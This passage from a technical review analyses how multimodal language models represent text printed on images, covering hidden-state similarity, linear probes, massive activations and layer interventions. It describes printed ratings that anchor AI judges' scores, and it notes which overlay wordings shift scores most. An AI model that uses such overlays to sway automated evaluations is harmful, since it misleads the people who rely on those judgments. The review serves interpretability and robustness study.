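The frequency of the spikes is also a problem, because an average cosine of 0.099 would require nearly every pair to have a spike in exactly one of its two images. If a quarter of the clean photographs had no spike and the overlaid versions never had one, that quarter of the pairs would keep a cosine near 0.87 and hold the average above 0.2. Street scenes may have spikes more often than the photographs in the study, but the corruptions usually added spikes, so a high rate in the clean photographs would probably mean a high rate in the overlaid ones.

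Indirect effects of the text spike cannot make the explanation work at L7, because they can begin only in the next layer. Other tokens attend strongly to the spike once it exists, which could change their vectors. But at L7, the feed-forward network creates the spike after attention has already run.

The recovery also fits poorly with the text spike as the cause of the drop in similarity. The spike stays large until the last two layers, which reduce it. By L35, the first of these layers has removed only about a fifth of the spike, but similarity is already back at 0.851. If the spike had caused the drop, most of the drop should remain at that point.

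The hypothesis that a massive activation caused the drop is therefore untested, with one exact match in its favour and several facts against it. It still deserves a test, because much about the pooling is unknown and a one-layer change of this size is hard to explain in other ways. Shalankin's interpretation, that the representations separate because the model has recognised the text, also deserves a test. The timing is the main evidence for both, and the text spike appears at layer 7 even in a model trained without images.

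### Corrective checks

A few checks on the stored hidden states would show how much of a curve comes from shared directions or massive activations. They need no new model runs if the researcher has kept each token's vector.

| Check | What it removes | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Centre the pooled vectors | Whatever all photographs share at a layer, including a constant text spike | The average should come from clean photographs only |
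| Drop the spike channels | The extreme values themselves | Other channels of the same token may also be large |
| Scale each token to length 1 before averaging | The extra weight of very long vectors | Real differences in length disappear too |
| Leave out the first token | The text spike, in many models | In Qwen3-VL chat prompts it is on the second token |
| Remove the main direction of variation | A dominant direction that centring leaves in place | That direction may be the printed text |

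The second check is especially simple for Qwen3-VL-4B, whose text and image spikes are both on channel 4. If the drop at L7 disappears when the cosine is computed without this channel, one of 2,560, a spike caused it. A spike could still be the cause if the drop remains, because a token with a spike can also have large values in other channels. In one token that Ngnawé and colleagues examined in the 8B version, the spike channel reached 7,008 and the next largest reached 436, against a median of 4.6. Scaling the tokens to length 1 would then be the better check, since it limits the influence of the whole token.

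The last check in the table can mislead if half of the vectors come from overlaid images. The direction in which the vectors vary most could then be the difference between photographs with and without text, and removing it would raise paired similarity and falsely suggest fusion. Computing the direction only from photographs without overlaid text reduces this risk.

Gahtan and colleagues ran their checks on the ordinary models as well as the odd one, which keeps a researcher from correcting only the results that look wrong. They also kept the plain average as their main measurement and used the checks to test its sensitivity. Applying the same approach to the fusion profiles would mean plotting all versions of each curve together for all five models. A fusion layer is much better supported if it stays in place under every check than if it moves or disappears.

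Both runs should also use the same software settings. Ngnawé and colleagues compared two implementations of attention that should give the same result apart from rounding. In Qwen3-VL-4B, 8 of 200 inputs had a spike under one implementation but not the other.

A more direct test would prevent the image spikes from forming. Ngnawé and colleagues did this by removing the trigger direction from the feed-forward network's input at the layer that produces them. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the share of clean inputs with a spike fell from 71% to zero, while accuracy on questions about images dropped by only 0.6 percentage points. Repeating the paired comparison with and without this change would show what the spikes contribute to the curve from L17 onward. The change would not affect L7, where the researcher would have to suppress the text spike instead.

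## Whether the printed text is still encoded and used at high similarity

Gemma 3 still represents the sentence "Rate this image as 8/10" printed on a street photograph at layer 15, even though the vectors for the photograph with and without it have a cosine similarity of 0.999. In Shalankin's other experiments, a simple classifier can identify the printed number from the hidden states almost without error, and the number shifts the model's ratings.

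### Reading the number from the hidden states

For each layer of the five models, Shalankin trained a linear probe, a logistic regression, to identify which of the six anchors was on the image. The probe gives each anchor k a weight vector w(k) and an offset b(k), computes w(k) · h + b(k) for a hidden state h, and picks the anchor with the highest result. Random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time.

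The accuracy figures come from five-fold cross-validation. The 4,200 overlaid images were split into five parts, and each part served once as the test set for a probe trained on the other four. All six versions of a photograph went into the same part, so no street appeared in both training and testing.

| Model | Breakthrough layer | Saturation layer | Maximum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM-V-4 | L4 (93.8%) | L12 | 100% |
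| Gemma 4 E4B | L6 (99.0%) | L12 | 99.98% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | L7 (98.5%) | L14 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | L8 (99.8%) | L12 | 100% |
| Gemma 3 4B | L12 (98.3%) | L34 | 99.95% |

MiniCPM-V-4's accuracy at its listed breakthrough layer is 93.8%, below the paper's 95% criterion. It reaches 99.71% at L7, so the true breakthrough is at L5, L6 or L7. The saturation layer is roughly where accuracy levels off, but Shalankin gives no exact rule for it, and one figure caption puts Gemma 4's at L6 instead of L12.

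Gemma 3 is the decisive case because its similarity peaks after its breakthrough. The probe misidentifies about 71 of the 4,200 images at L12 and only about two at L34. Shalankin gives no accuracy for L15, but describes accuracy in all the models as climbing steeply and then levelling off, so it is probably at least as high at L15 as at L12. Between L1 and L15, the similarity between the clean and overlaid images rises from 0.983 to 0.999, while the printed number becomes much easier for the probe to read.

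The probe's better-than-chance accuracy shows that the overlaid images are still distinguishable from the clean ones, even though the probe never received a clean image. If the vectors for each of the six overlaid versions had the same distribution as those for clean photographs, they would also have the same distribution as one another, and no probe could do better than chance. This assumes that the cosines and the probe results come from the same vectors, which they probably do, since Shalankin stored one set of vectors to keep the analyses consistent.

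### Why a cosine of 0.999 leaves room for the number

Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.999 still differ by 4.5% of that length. Whether a probe can detect this difference depends on how much photographs ordinarily vary in the same direction.

Suppose the overlay moves every vector by 4.5% of its length in the same direction, and that photographs otherwise vary along this direction with a standard deviation of 1% of that length. A cutoff halfway between the clean and overlaid groups is then 2.25 standard deviations from the centre of each. If the variation is normally distributed, this cutoff classifies 98.8% of images correctly. The cosine between the two versions of a photograph is about 0.999 in every row below.

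| Ordinary variation along the direction | Accuracy at telling overlaid from clean |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | over 99.99% |
| 1% | 98.8% |
| 2% | 87% |
| 4.5% | 69% |

A variation of 1% or less in a single direction is plausible because a vector of 2,560 numbers can vary in so many directions. If unrelated photographs had a cosine of 0.98 at some layer, each vector would typically differ from the average vector by about 14% of its length. Spread evenly over 2,560 directions, that is 0.3% of its length in each. Real variation is uneven, and a few directions account for much of it, so most of the others vary even less.

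Identifying the number is harder than detecting the overlay, since "2/10" and "8/10" differ by a single digit. If the six anchors were evenly spaced along one line, neighbouring anchors would have to be about 4.6 standard deviations apart for the probe to reach 98.3%. But a probe can combine many directions. Two groups that differ by one standard deviation in each of n independent directions are √n standard deviations apart overall, so 22 such directions would be enough, and none would need to contribute much to the vector's length.

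The probe can fully correct for the shared component that pushes cosines towards 1. If a layer adds the same vector g to every hidden state, each result w(k) · h + b(k) changes by w(k) · g, which is the same for every image. Subtracting that amount from b(k) restores the original results.

In other multimodal models too, probes can detect differences between hidden states whose cosine similarity is high. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on 493 pairs of images. Each pair showed an object in its usual colour and in an altered one, such as a yellow banana and a blue one. At a layer between about a quarter and half of the way through each model, the cosines ranged from 0.899 to 0.978, and five of the ten models would pass Shalankin's threshold. Yet probes could already identify the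 colour well at a tenth of the depth, and almost perfectly at half. In every model, the length of the difference between the two hidden states grew steadily up to the last layer.

*When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a linear probe with cosine similarity on the same hidden states from text-only models. Three models held conversations as 30 invented characters, and the researchers used each method to try to identify the character. The cosine method relied on the labels of the ten most similar hidden states. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.73 and 0.97 and the cosine method between 0.56 and 0.77. Centring the hidden states did not close the gap.

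The gap was much smaller when the task was judging the sentiment of single sentences, so cosine similarity is not always a poor guide. Its usefulness seems to depend on whether the information lies along directions in which the vectors vary widely. Sun and colleagues found that keeping only the ten directions of greatest variation made the cosine method slightly worse, but keeping ten directions from the trained probe made it clearly better.

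Shalankin's vectors show a similar pattern. The six anchors overlapped heavily when a standard method reduced the vectors to two dimensions, even though the probes could separate the anchors almost perfectly using all 2,560 dimensions.

### What the probe may be detecting

A probe that identifies the number correctly does not prove that the model has read it. Shalankin also makes this point and treats text reading as a hypothesis that needs its own test. The probe could instead rely on the shapes of the digits, such as the straight strokes of a 4 or the two loops of an 8.

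The probe could also use the width of the white box, which is larger for "10/10". A probe that detected only this width would identify every 10 and guess among the other five, for an accuracy of 33%. That is far below 98%, but accuracies in the early layers could still rise well above 16.7% before any digit is readable.

The probe's mistakes are slightly better evidence of meaning. At intermediate layers, between 50 and 100% of its errors confused neighbouring anchors, such as 4 and 6, compared with the 33% expected from random errors. Shalankin takes this as a sign that the models represent the numbers in order. However, 6 and 8 are neighbours that also look alike, so ruling out visual similarity would require counting the errors for each pair separately. A stronger test would be to train the probe on digits and apply it to images with the numbers written as words, because shape could not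 explain why it identified "eight" as 8.

Low accuracy in the early layers does not necessarily mean that the number is missing there. Both Gemma models receive the image only at the input, so whatever L12 of Gemma 3 contains about the number must have come from the starting vectors and passed through the layers in between, including those where a probe cannot find it. One reason it might be hard to find is that the text is placed at random, so the digit falls in different image tokens in different photographs. A linear probe on an average over tokens needs the digit to have a similar effect on the vector wherever it appears. The breakthrough layer is therefore where the number becomes easy to read from the pooled vector, and it may have been available to the model earlier.

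### How the number changes the ratings

Shalankin measured the effect of the anchors on the ratings with a statistic called η² (eta squared):

η² = variation between the average ratings for each anchor / total variation in ratings.

This measure is 0 if the average rating is the same whatever the printed number, and 1 if the printed number alone determines the rating. Among the six models, it ranged from 0.18 for Gemma 4 to 0.77 for Qwen3-VL-8B, with the other four between 0.37 and 0.63. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average rating shift was 0.63 points for Gemma 4 and 2.42 for Qwen3-VL-8B.

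When asked directly for a score, Qwen3-VL-8B gave every photograph with a printed 2, 4, 6 or 8 exactly that rating. A printed 8 raised its ratings by 3.37 points on average, and a printed 0 lowered them by 3.99. MiniCPM-V-4's ratings changed less, rising 1.04 points for an 8 and falling 1.93 for a 0. Asking the models to analyse the image step by step first did not remove the effect.

The wording around the number also matters. Shalankin tried three alternatives to "Rate this image as X/10" on Qwen3-VL-4B, MiniCPM-V-4 and Gemma 4. "Score: X/10" had the largest effect, and "Another person rated this X/10" generally had the smallest. With only "X/10" on the image, Gemma 4's ratings did not change significantly. This suggests that at least some of the surrounding words influence the rating, and is hard to explain if the model reacts only to a digit's shape or the white box.

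Each photograph is its own control, so these comparisons are good evidence that the printed text causes the change in rating. They do not show which hidden states carry the effect.

The printed numbers moved Qwen3-VL-4B's ratings by 2.09 points on average, compared with 0.85 for blur and compression. Shalankin's abstract describes the anchor effects as 2.5 times larger than those of severe degradation, but the 0.85 average covers three strengths of blur and three of JPEG compression, some of them mild. Moderate compression raised the ratings, by 0.69 and 0.58 points. The strongest blur, which left the photographs nearly unrecognisable, lowered them by 2.15 points, about as much as the printed numbers moved them.

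No people rated the photographs, so the experiment shows that the ratings change but not whether they become less accurate. Two standard automatic measures of image quality correlated only weakly with the models' ratings (below 0.3 in absolute value), but those measures may not match human taste either. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* did have human scores, for how well 500 generated images matched their instructions. Of the manipulations it tested, printing the full instruction on the image most consistently raised the models' scores. The task was different, but the printed text clearly made those judgments worse.

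### Whether the fusion profile predicts susceptibility

Early fusion does not consistently go with resistance to the printed numbers, as it should if it meant that visual content had overridden the text. Both Gemma models fuse early, but only Gemma 4 resists the numbers, with the lowest η² of all. Gemma 3 reaches fusion even earlier, yet its η² is at least 0.37, more than twice as high. Shalankin also names Qwen3.5-4B as one of the most resistant models, and it has no fusion layer.

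Shalankin suggests that Gemma 4's hybrid attention may make it resistant, but Gemma 3 shares that design.

Five models can hardly establish a relationship between fusion and susceptibility. Two of them have a fusion layer, and if fusion and susceptibility were unrelated, those two would still be the most resistant pair one time in ten. A rank correlation between peak similarity and susceptibility would have to be perfect to be significant at the 5% level, and it is not, because Gemma 3 has the highest peak and Gemma 4 the lowest susceptibility.

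*Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) trained five variants of one multimodal model on the same data for the same number of steps. Each variant produces intermediate vectors before it answers, and training pushes these vectors to resemble features of the relevant part of the image. Variants whose vectors matched those features more closely by cosine tended to do worse on a visual search test, with a correlation of −0.94. This correlation depends largely on the gap between two groups. Three variants had cosines of 0.46 to 0.56 and accuracies near 70%, while the other two had cosines of about 0.77 and accuracies of 57%. Still, the result is a clear warning against treating a high cosine as a sign that a model handles images well.

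Probe accuracy cannot explain the differences in susceptibility either. The maximum accuracy is at least 99.95% in all five models, while η² ranges from 0.18 to 0.63. Probes decode the printed number almost perfectly from Gemma 4's hidden states, yet the model's ratings follow the number least of the five.

### Predicting the model's rating

Shalankin also trained probes to predict the rating that a model gives to a clean photograph, using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. R² measures the share of the variation in ratings that the probes' predictions account for. An R² of 0 means a probe does no better than always predicting the average rating, and 1 means its predictions are perfect.

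| Model | First layer with R² above 0.5 | Best layer for the rating | Best R² | Saturation layer for the anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | L1 | L34 | 0.85 | L34 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | L1 | L29 | 0.91 | L12 |
| MiniCPM-V-4 | L4 | L16 | 0.81 | L12 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | L4 | L21 | 0.85 | L14 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | L12 | L20 | 0.69 | L12 |

Shalankin concludes that in all five models, the layers where the anchor probe saturates are not the best ones for predicting the rating. The table supports this for four models, but in Gemma 3 the probe saturates at L34, which is also the best layer for prediction. Where Shalankin gives details, the gap is also moderate, with R² already about 0.73 at the saturation layer in Qwen3-VL-4B and MiniCPM-V-4.

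These probes predict the model's own judgment, whatever it is based on, although Shalankin calls the target visual quality. A later layer might predict that judgment better because more of the computation behind it is complete. But closeness to the output can't fully explain which layer predicts best, because in four of the models the best layer is only 50% to 70% of the way through.

A researcher could also connect the two kinds of probe by training the rating probe on clean photographs, as Shalankin did, and then applying it to the overlaid ones. If its predictions start to rise and fall with the printed number at some layer, the number is affecting the same directions the probe uses to predict the rating. This could happen while paired similarity stays at 0.999, and it would be much closer to what people mean by fusion. The test needs only the stored vectors, so the model doesn't have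 to be run again.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

The printed number affects the rating, but the signal that a probe finds may not contribute to that effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that a probe may detect a feature that only correlates with the property of interest, and that later layers may never use what it detects.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) found that how well a probe decodes information from a hidden state can differ from how much that state affects the model's output. Huang and Chang trained an image classifier to count black shapes, then copied the hidden states of individual patches from one image into another to see whether the count changed. In the last layers, a probe could decode the count with over 90% accuracy from patches containing a shape, but copying those patches had no effect. In the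 middle layers, the probe decoded the count poorly from the same kind of patch, but copying it could change the answer.

Part of the reason is that this classifier computes its answer from a single special token, so the other tokens can no longer affect the answer once they reach the last layer. A multimodal language model has the same limitation, since it computes the next word from the last token. If Shalankin averaged over image tokens, the 99.95% accuracy at L34 of Gemma 3 reflects information that can have little or no effect on the rating, because L34 is at or near the end of the network. The 98.3% at L12 is more relevant because many layers follow it.

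Results from language models are mixed. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truthfulness in Gemma 2 9B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a hidden state into many separate features, to list the features the probe relied on most and the features the model's true-or-false answers were most sensitive to. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that were on both lists changed 13 to 27% of the answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

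Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, tested the Pythia language models at eight stages of training. Probes could read the target information almost perfectly from the first stage onward, but pushing hidden states along the probe's direction had no clear effect on the answer in 43 of 48 combinations of model and stage. A direction that works well for reading information can therefore work poorly for changing it. The model may still use the information in another form that such a push would not disturb.

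By contrast, *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) found that the information about diagrams that probes could read from Qwen3-VL-8B's hidden states contributed to its answers. At the positions where probes were most accurate, the researchers replaced the hidden states with an average over the dataset. The model then got more questions about the colours, shapes and number of nodes wrong.

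Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing a model's hidden states for a blue banana with those for a yellow one often changed its answer from "blue" to "yellow", so the models do use these states. But how strongly the states encoded the colour hardly predicted which answer a model would give. Probes detected blue with almost the same confidence when a model wrongly answered "yellow" as when it answered correctly. The correct and incorrect cases differed in how strongly the final layer favoured one answer over the other.

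The same check is possible for the printed numbers. Some photographs' ratings move a long way towards the anchor, while others barely change. If the anchor probe is equally confident in both cases, the difference must come from what later layers do with the number, not from how clearly it is encoded.

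## Locating text processing by intervening on the model

Comparing hidden states does not show whether a model's answers depend on them, so Steinberg and Gal changed the hidden states while models read text in photographs. They estimated the directions in which text moves a hidden state, removed those directions from the hidden states at chosen layers, and measured how much worse the models became at reading.

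### Removing the text directions

The method starts from the text-difference vector at each layer ℓ, which is the hidden state of the original photograph minus that of its inpainted copy:

Δh(ℓ) = h_original(ℓ) − h_inpainted(ℓ).

The scene is nearly the same in both photographs, so most of it cancels out. Steinberg and Gal computed these vectors for 315 photographs from EgoTextVQA, a collection of first-person pictures that contain signs, labels and screens. They kept other photographs for testing.

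Next, they used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the text-difference vectors vary most. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. For the four vectors (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2), the first component lies along the horizontal axis and explains 32/40, or 80%, of the variance.

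Finally, they removed the first N components from the hidden states:

h_new(ℓ) = h(ℓ) − α Σ (h(ℓ) · pc(i)) pc(i),

where the sum runs from i = 1 to N, each pc(i) has length 1, and α sets the strength of the removal. Steinberg and Gal always used α = 1, which removes the components completely. If h is (3, 4) and the only component is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). They changed every token in this way, typed words included, both while the model processed its input and while it wrote its answer.

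This removes slightly more than the text. The new vector is zero along each removed direction, whereas the vector for a photograph without text would normally have some other value there. It also loses anything else the model represents along those directions.

### The layers where removal harms reading most

Steinberg and Gal tested three sizes of Qwen3-VL, along with Phi-4-multimodal and InternVL3.5-4B. They also applied the directions learned on EgoTextVQA to OCRBench, which covers many styles of text, and InfoVQA, a set of questions about infographics. The table gives the largest drop in accuracy, in percentage points, and the layer where it occurred.

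| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | InfoVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 at L18 | 30.8 at L30 | 22.0 at L4 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 at L26 | 20.0 at L26 | 72.0 at L26 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 44.3 at L8 | 4.0 at L1 | 18.0 at L10 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 at L2 | 69.0 at L2 | 29.0 at L17 |

The 8B version of Qwen3-VL was most sensitive at L17, where its accuracy on EgoTextVQA fell from 92.0% to 42.3%.

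The directions mostly transferred. Removing those common to signs and labels also made the models worse at reading infographics, though Phi-4 lost only 4 points on OCRBench. The most sensitive layer transferred less well. In Qwen3-VL-4B it moved from the middle of the network to L30 (83% of the depth) on one test and L4 (11%) on the other. Steinberg and Gal describe such shifts as movements within a model's depth band, but both layers are well outside L16 to L20, the band they identify as this model's reading bottleneck.

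They suggest that the location depends on how the image enters the language model. Qwen3-VL adds visual features over its first three layers, which may delay text processing until the middle of the network, while Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 receive the whole image at the input. InternVL3.5-4B is a useful comparison because it is built on the same language model as Qwen3-VL-4B, though their vision encoders and training also differ.

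InternVL3.5's results complicate the explanation. Removing five components at L19 to L22 lowered its reading accuracy by 73.2 points, almost as much as the largest drop at L2, and hardly affected its other abilities. Steinberg and Gal treat these layers as a control outside the bottleneck. The intervention covered four layers instead of one, but by the standard they apply to Qwen3-VL-4B, L19 to L22 would be a better candidate for the reading band than L2.

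The bottleneck is the layer where removing a few directions reduces reading performance most, which may not be the layer where the model does the reading. Text that a model uses at a late layer must already be present in some form at earlier ones, so removing every trace of it there would also prevent reading. The size of the drop at each layer depends on how much of the necessary information the removed directions carried.

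### Controls and side effects

Painting over part of a photograph can leave traces that might have produced the text-difference vectors. To test this, Steinberg and Gal painted over random regions without text, matched to the text regions in number, size and shape. The first component then explained only 12.3% of the variance, and removing the resulting directions lowered reading accuracy by 0.1 points. Painting over the text with a different inpainting model, or simply blurring it, gave nearly the same results as the original method. The effect therefore seems to come from the text.

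In another controlled test, Steinberg and Gal switched off attention heads, which compute separate sets of attention weights in parallel within each attention layer. They chose the 93 of Qwen3-VL-4B's 720 heads that attended more to text than to the background. Reading fell by 8.2 points, while accuracy at counting objects rose by 5.0. Switching off 93 random heads instead lowered reading by only 2.1 points on average and counting by 6.8. The selected heads clustered in the middle layers, so a stricter control would have drawn the random heads from the same layers.

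Removing text directions also improved counting. When Steinberg and Gal removed three components at layers 16 to 20, Qwen3-VL-4B's counting accuracy rose from 91.4% to 98.3%, while reading fell by 76.3 points. They suggest that text competes with other visual information for space in the residual stream.

This gain was the best of 14 settings, in which the change in counting ranged from −18.5 to +6.9 points. The evidence for competition would be stronger if the researchers had chosen the setting on one set of images and measured the gain on another. The paper's tables are also inconsistent for some settings. For three components at L17 to L20, one table implies a gain of 2.1 points and another lists a loss of 3.5, though the 6.9-point gain is the same in both.

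Removing components also impaired abilities other than reading. At L18, removing five components lowered Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy on general questions about photographs from 75% to 62%, although doing the same at L17 or L19 lowered it by at most 3 points. In InternVL3.5, removing a single component at L2 reduced accuracy on spatial questions from 69.2% to 25.0%. A model that has lost much of its ability to interpret images will also fail to read, so the large drop in reading accuracy at L2 is weak evidence that this layer has a special role in reading.

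### How many directions the text occupies

At L17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, the first principal component of the text-difference vectors explains 72.9% of their variance. Shalankin also ran a principal component analysis, on the street photographs with printed ratings, and found that the first component explained only 11.7% (MiniCPM-V-4) to 24.6% (Qwen3-VL-4B) of the variance, both at L14.

The two figures are compatible because Shalankin analysed the hidden states themselves, which also vary with the street. Suppose differences between streets contribute 90 units of variance, with 20 in the largest direction, and the text contributes 10 units, with 7.3 in its largest direction. If the street and text directions are at right angles, the first component of the hidden states is a street direction and explains 20% of the variance. Subtracting the hidden states for the textless version of each photograph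 removes the street's 90 units and leaves the text's variance unchanged, so the first component then explains 7.3/10, or 73%.

Shalankin gives essentially this explanation and adds that the lower figure does not necessarily mean the text signal is less concentrated. Yet in the paper's conclusion, Shalankin cites the gap as confirmation that being influenced by text differs from reading it. The two figures describe different quantities, so they cannot support that claim.

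A fairer comparison would subtract each clean street photograph's hidden state from that of its overlaid version and analyse the differences. Even then, the printed sentences would vary only in the number, unlike the text in EgoTextVQA, which varies in almost everything. Standard principal component analysis also subtracts the average vector first. With nearly identical sentences, this would remove most of the text's effect on the hidden state and leave mainly the differences between numbers and positions.

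The 72.9% might also partly reflect massive activations. Ngnawé and colleagues found that image tokens in Qwen3-VL-4B acquire them at layer 16, the start of Steinberg and Gal's band (both papers appear to number layers from 0). If removing the text from a photograph also removed a massive activation, the text-difference vector would consist almost entirely of that activation. The random-region control is evidence against this, since painting over other parts of a photograph should sometimes remove one too. Repeating the analysis without the affected channel would show whether massive activations contribute to the result.

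### Swapping and dropping image tokens

*Vision Function Layer in Multimodal LLMs* (Shi, Yu and Yang, 2025) replaces what the model has stored about the image instead of removing directions. While a model writes an answer, it keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory at every layer, and new tokens attend to them. Token swapping overwrites the image tokens' keys and values at one layer with those from a different image, while the other layers keep those from the original. If the answer changes, the model was using the image tokens at that layer.

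To study reading, Shi and colleagues made pairs of images that each showed a different word on a blank background. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, swapping the two images' representations at layer 22 changed 92.8% of the answers, the highest rate of any layer, even though the other 27 layers still contained the original word. In similar experiments, the rate peaked at layer 12 for counting objects and at layer 18 for locating them.

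The reading test was lenient: it counted any change in the answer, even if the model did not produce the word from the other image. For locating objects, the answer had to match the position in the other image. The swap also takes place after the model has processed the question, so it detects information the model draws directly from the image tokens when answering, but misses information that had already passed into the question's tokens.

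Token dropping removes all image tokens from a given layer onward. It is cruder than swapping but works on ordinary test questions, for which matched pairs of images are hard to make. If U(ℓ) stands for the image tokens at layer ℓ, the model normally has U(1) to U(28) available. Swapping at layer k changes only U(k), while dropping from layer k leaves only U(1) to U(k−1).

For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the scores were:

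| Image tokens removed from | Reading text in photographs (TextVQA) | OCRBench | Spatial questions (CV-Bench) | Whether an object is present (POPE) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no layers | 82.8 | 82.2 | 80.8 | 86.1 |
| last 4 layers | 74.1 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 86.3 |
| last 8 layers | 15.3 | 5.5 | 80.6 | 86.2 |
| last 12 layers | 13.8 | 3.7 | 69.1 | 79.5 |

Dropping image tokens from the last eight layers instead of the last four makes reading collapse, so the model needs the image tokens in those four additional layers to read text. This agrees well with the peak at layer 22. Scores for spatial questions and object presence hardly change, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

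These late layers can be consistent with the early peaks in Phi-4 and InternVL3.5, even though Qwen2.5-VL also receives the image only at the input. Removing directions at an early layer destroys information that later layers would have used, so the damage can appear at L2 even if the model does not use the image tokens for its answer until much later.

### Comparing the results for Qwen3-VL-4B

Only Qwen3-VL-4B has both a fusion profile and a subspace-removal experiment. Shalankin's layer numbers are probably one higher than Steinberg and Gal's for the same layer, so the table also gives Shalankin's numbers counted from 0.

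| Result | Layer as reported | Layer counted from 0 | Model version | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of clean and overlaid images drops to 0.099 | L7 | 6 | Thinking | street photographs with a printed rating |
| Probe identifies the printed number | L7 | 6 | Thinking | the same |
| Probe's accuracy levels off | L14 | 13 | Thinking | the same |
| Removing text directions harms reading most | L16 to L20 | 16 to 20 | Instruct | everyday photographs with natural text |

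The number becomes readable about ten layers before the band where removal does the most damage. Shalankin considers this the expected order, because information has to be available before the model can depend on it. That is plausible, but the two papers used different versions of the model, different images and different tasks (rating a street and answering questions about text).

The interventions do not single out L7. Steinberg and Gal found a smaller peak in sensitivity at layer 2, where the last additional visual features enter, but reported none around layer 6. The model could still begin to process text there if the information is spread over more directions than they removed. No intervention yet supports the idea that the similarity drops because the model has recognised the text.

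A similarity curve could not settle this even with perfect measurements, because it shows how far the text moves a vector but not whether the answer depends on that movement. At L17 of the Instruct version, removing one direction out of 2,560 lowered reading accuracy by 32 points. A difference in that direction could greatly affect the answer while barely changing the cosine similarity.

### Damage to shared functions

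An intervention can stop a model from reading by damaging something that reading shares with other tasks. Baek, Chang and colleagues looked for attention heads that focused most strongly on the relevant printed characters while the model copied them (*How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, 2025). Switching off the top 20 in Qwen2-VL-7B lowered its score on questions about scanned documents from 76.3 to 59.7, while switching off random heads lowered it only to 75.1. Switching off the top 20 had little effect on one set of typed questions, where the score fell from 58.0 to 56.8. They concluded that reading heads are distinct from retrieval heads, which find and copy passages in typed text.

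Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *From Retrieval to Recognition*. In the 2B version of the same model, 13 to 17 of the top 20 reading heads were also among the top 20 retrieval heads, depending on whether the image showed text, a table or a formula. With the reading heads for ordinary text switched off, the share of a typed passage that the model could find and repeat fell from 91% to 36%.

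The two papers differ less in the overlaps they report than in their conclusions. Baek and colleagues report a Jaccard similarity of 0.347, which is the number of heads in both groups divided by the number in at least one. For two groups of 20, that would mean about 10 shared heads.

If Huangfu and colleagues are right, tests of counting and spatial reasoning can miss the main side effect. Intervening on the heads used for both reading and retrieval barely affected whether the model could tell if an object was present, so testing only for object presence would have made the intervention look harmless. Similarly, an intervention might weaken a printed rating's effect as an anchor because the model can no longer copy numbers, even if it still recognises them.

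Huangfu and colleagues also tried a much narrower intervention, using two images that were identical except that one showed "Score = 3" and the other "Score = 8". For the shared heads, they kept the attention weights from the first image but took the values at the digit's position from the second. This raised the logit for "8" relative to "3" by 5.1 (logits are the numbers from which the model computes the probability of each next token). Using random heads from the same layers raised it by only 0.4, and using the shared heads at the wrong place in the image had no effect. The shared heads therefore carry information about which digit is printed, but they do not determine the answer alone, since the model still answered "3".

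### Alternative routes through the model

A model can also compensate for an intervention, so blocking a route may have no effect even if the model normally uses it. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in Qwen3-VL-4B. While the model named the shape in a simple drawing, the researchers replaced the hidden states of the question's tokens at every layer with those from a drawing of a different shape. Every answer still named the shape in the original drawing, so the last token must normally get the shape directly from the image tokens. But when they blocked all attention from the last token to the image tokens, accuracy stayed at 100%, because the model used the information also held in the question's tokens.

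The normal route depended on the task and the prompt. For questions about the relative position of two shapes, 98% of answers followed the question's tokens. For naming a shape, listing the permitted answers in the prompt shifted the model partly towards the route through the question. Salazar and colleagues did not test printed text, but a printed number might well take a different route when the model is asked for a rating from 0 to 10 than when it is asked to transcribe the number.

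*Believing Is Seeing* (Vankadaru and DuTell, 2026) tested eleven models on images that contradict expectations, such as a pirate with an eagle instead of a parrot on one shoulder. Switching off the 20 heads that contributed most to the answer shown in the image reversed 1.8 to 25.2% of the answers that had followed the image, more than switching off any random set of heads in the same model. Strengthening those 20 heads corrected only 12 to 33% of the answers that had ignored the image. Heads that a model needs for some of its correct answers may therefore be unable to correct most of its mistakes.

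For the street photographs, a direct test would exchange hidden states between the two versions of each image, without estimating text directions. Shalankin proposes interventions for future work but has not yet run any. In Gemma 3, a researcher could run the model on the overlaid photograph and, at L15, replace the image tokens' hidden states with those from the clean photograph. The two sets of hidden states have a similarity of 0.999 if Shalankin pooled over image tokens. If the rating returned to its value for the clean photograph, that would mean the small difference between the two sets carries the printed number's effect from that layer on. If the rating stayed close to the printed number, enough information to keep it there would already have reached the tokens after the image. Repeating the exchange at every layer would show where the number's influence leaves the image tokens.

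## Other measures of where vision and language combine

Shalankin's fusion layer is the first layer where a photograph with words on it has nearly the same vector as the photograph without them. In *Where Does Vision Meet Language?*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) use the same term for a layer where hiding the image makes a model's answers much worse. Other researchers look for the layer where image tokens start to resemble typed words, or where the typed prompt starts to draw on the image. These layers can differ within the same model, and published results range from the first layer to the last few.

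### Hiding the image at one layer

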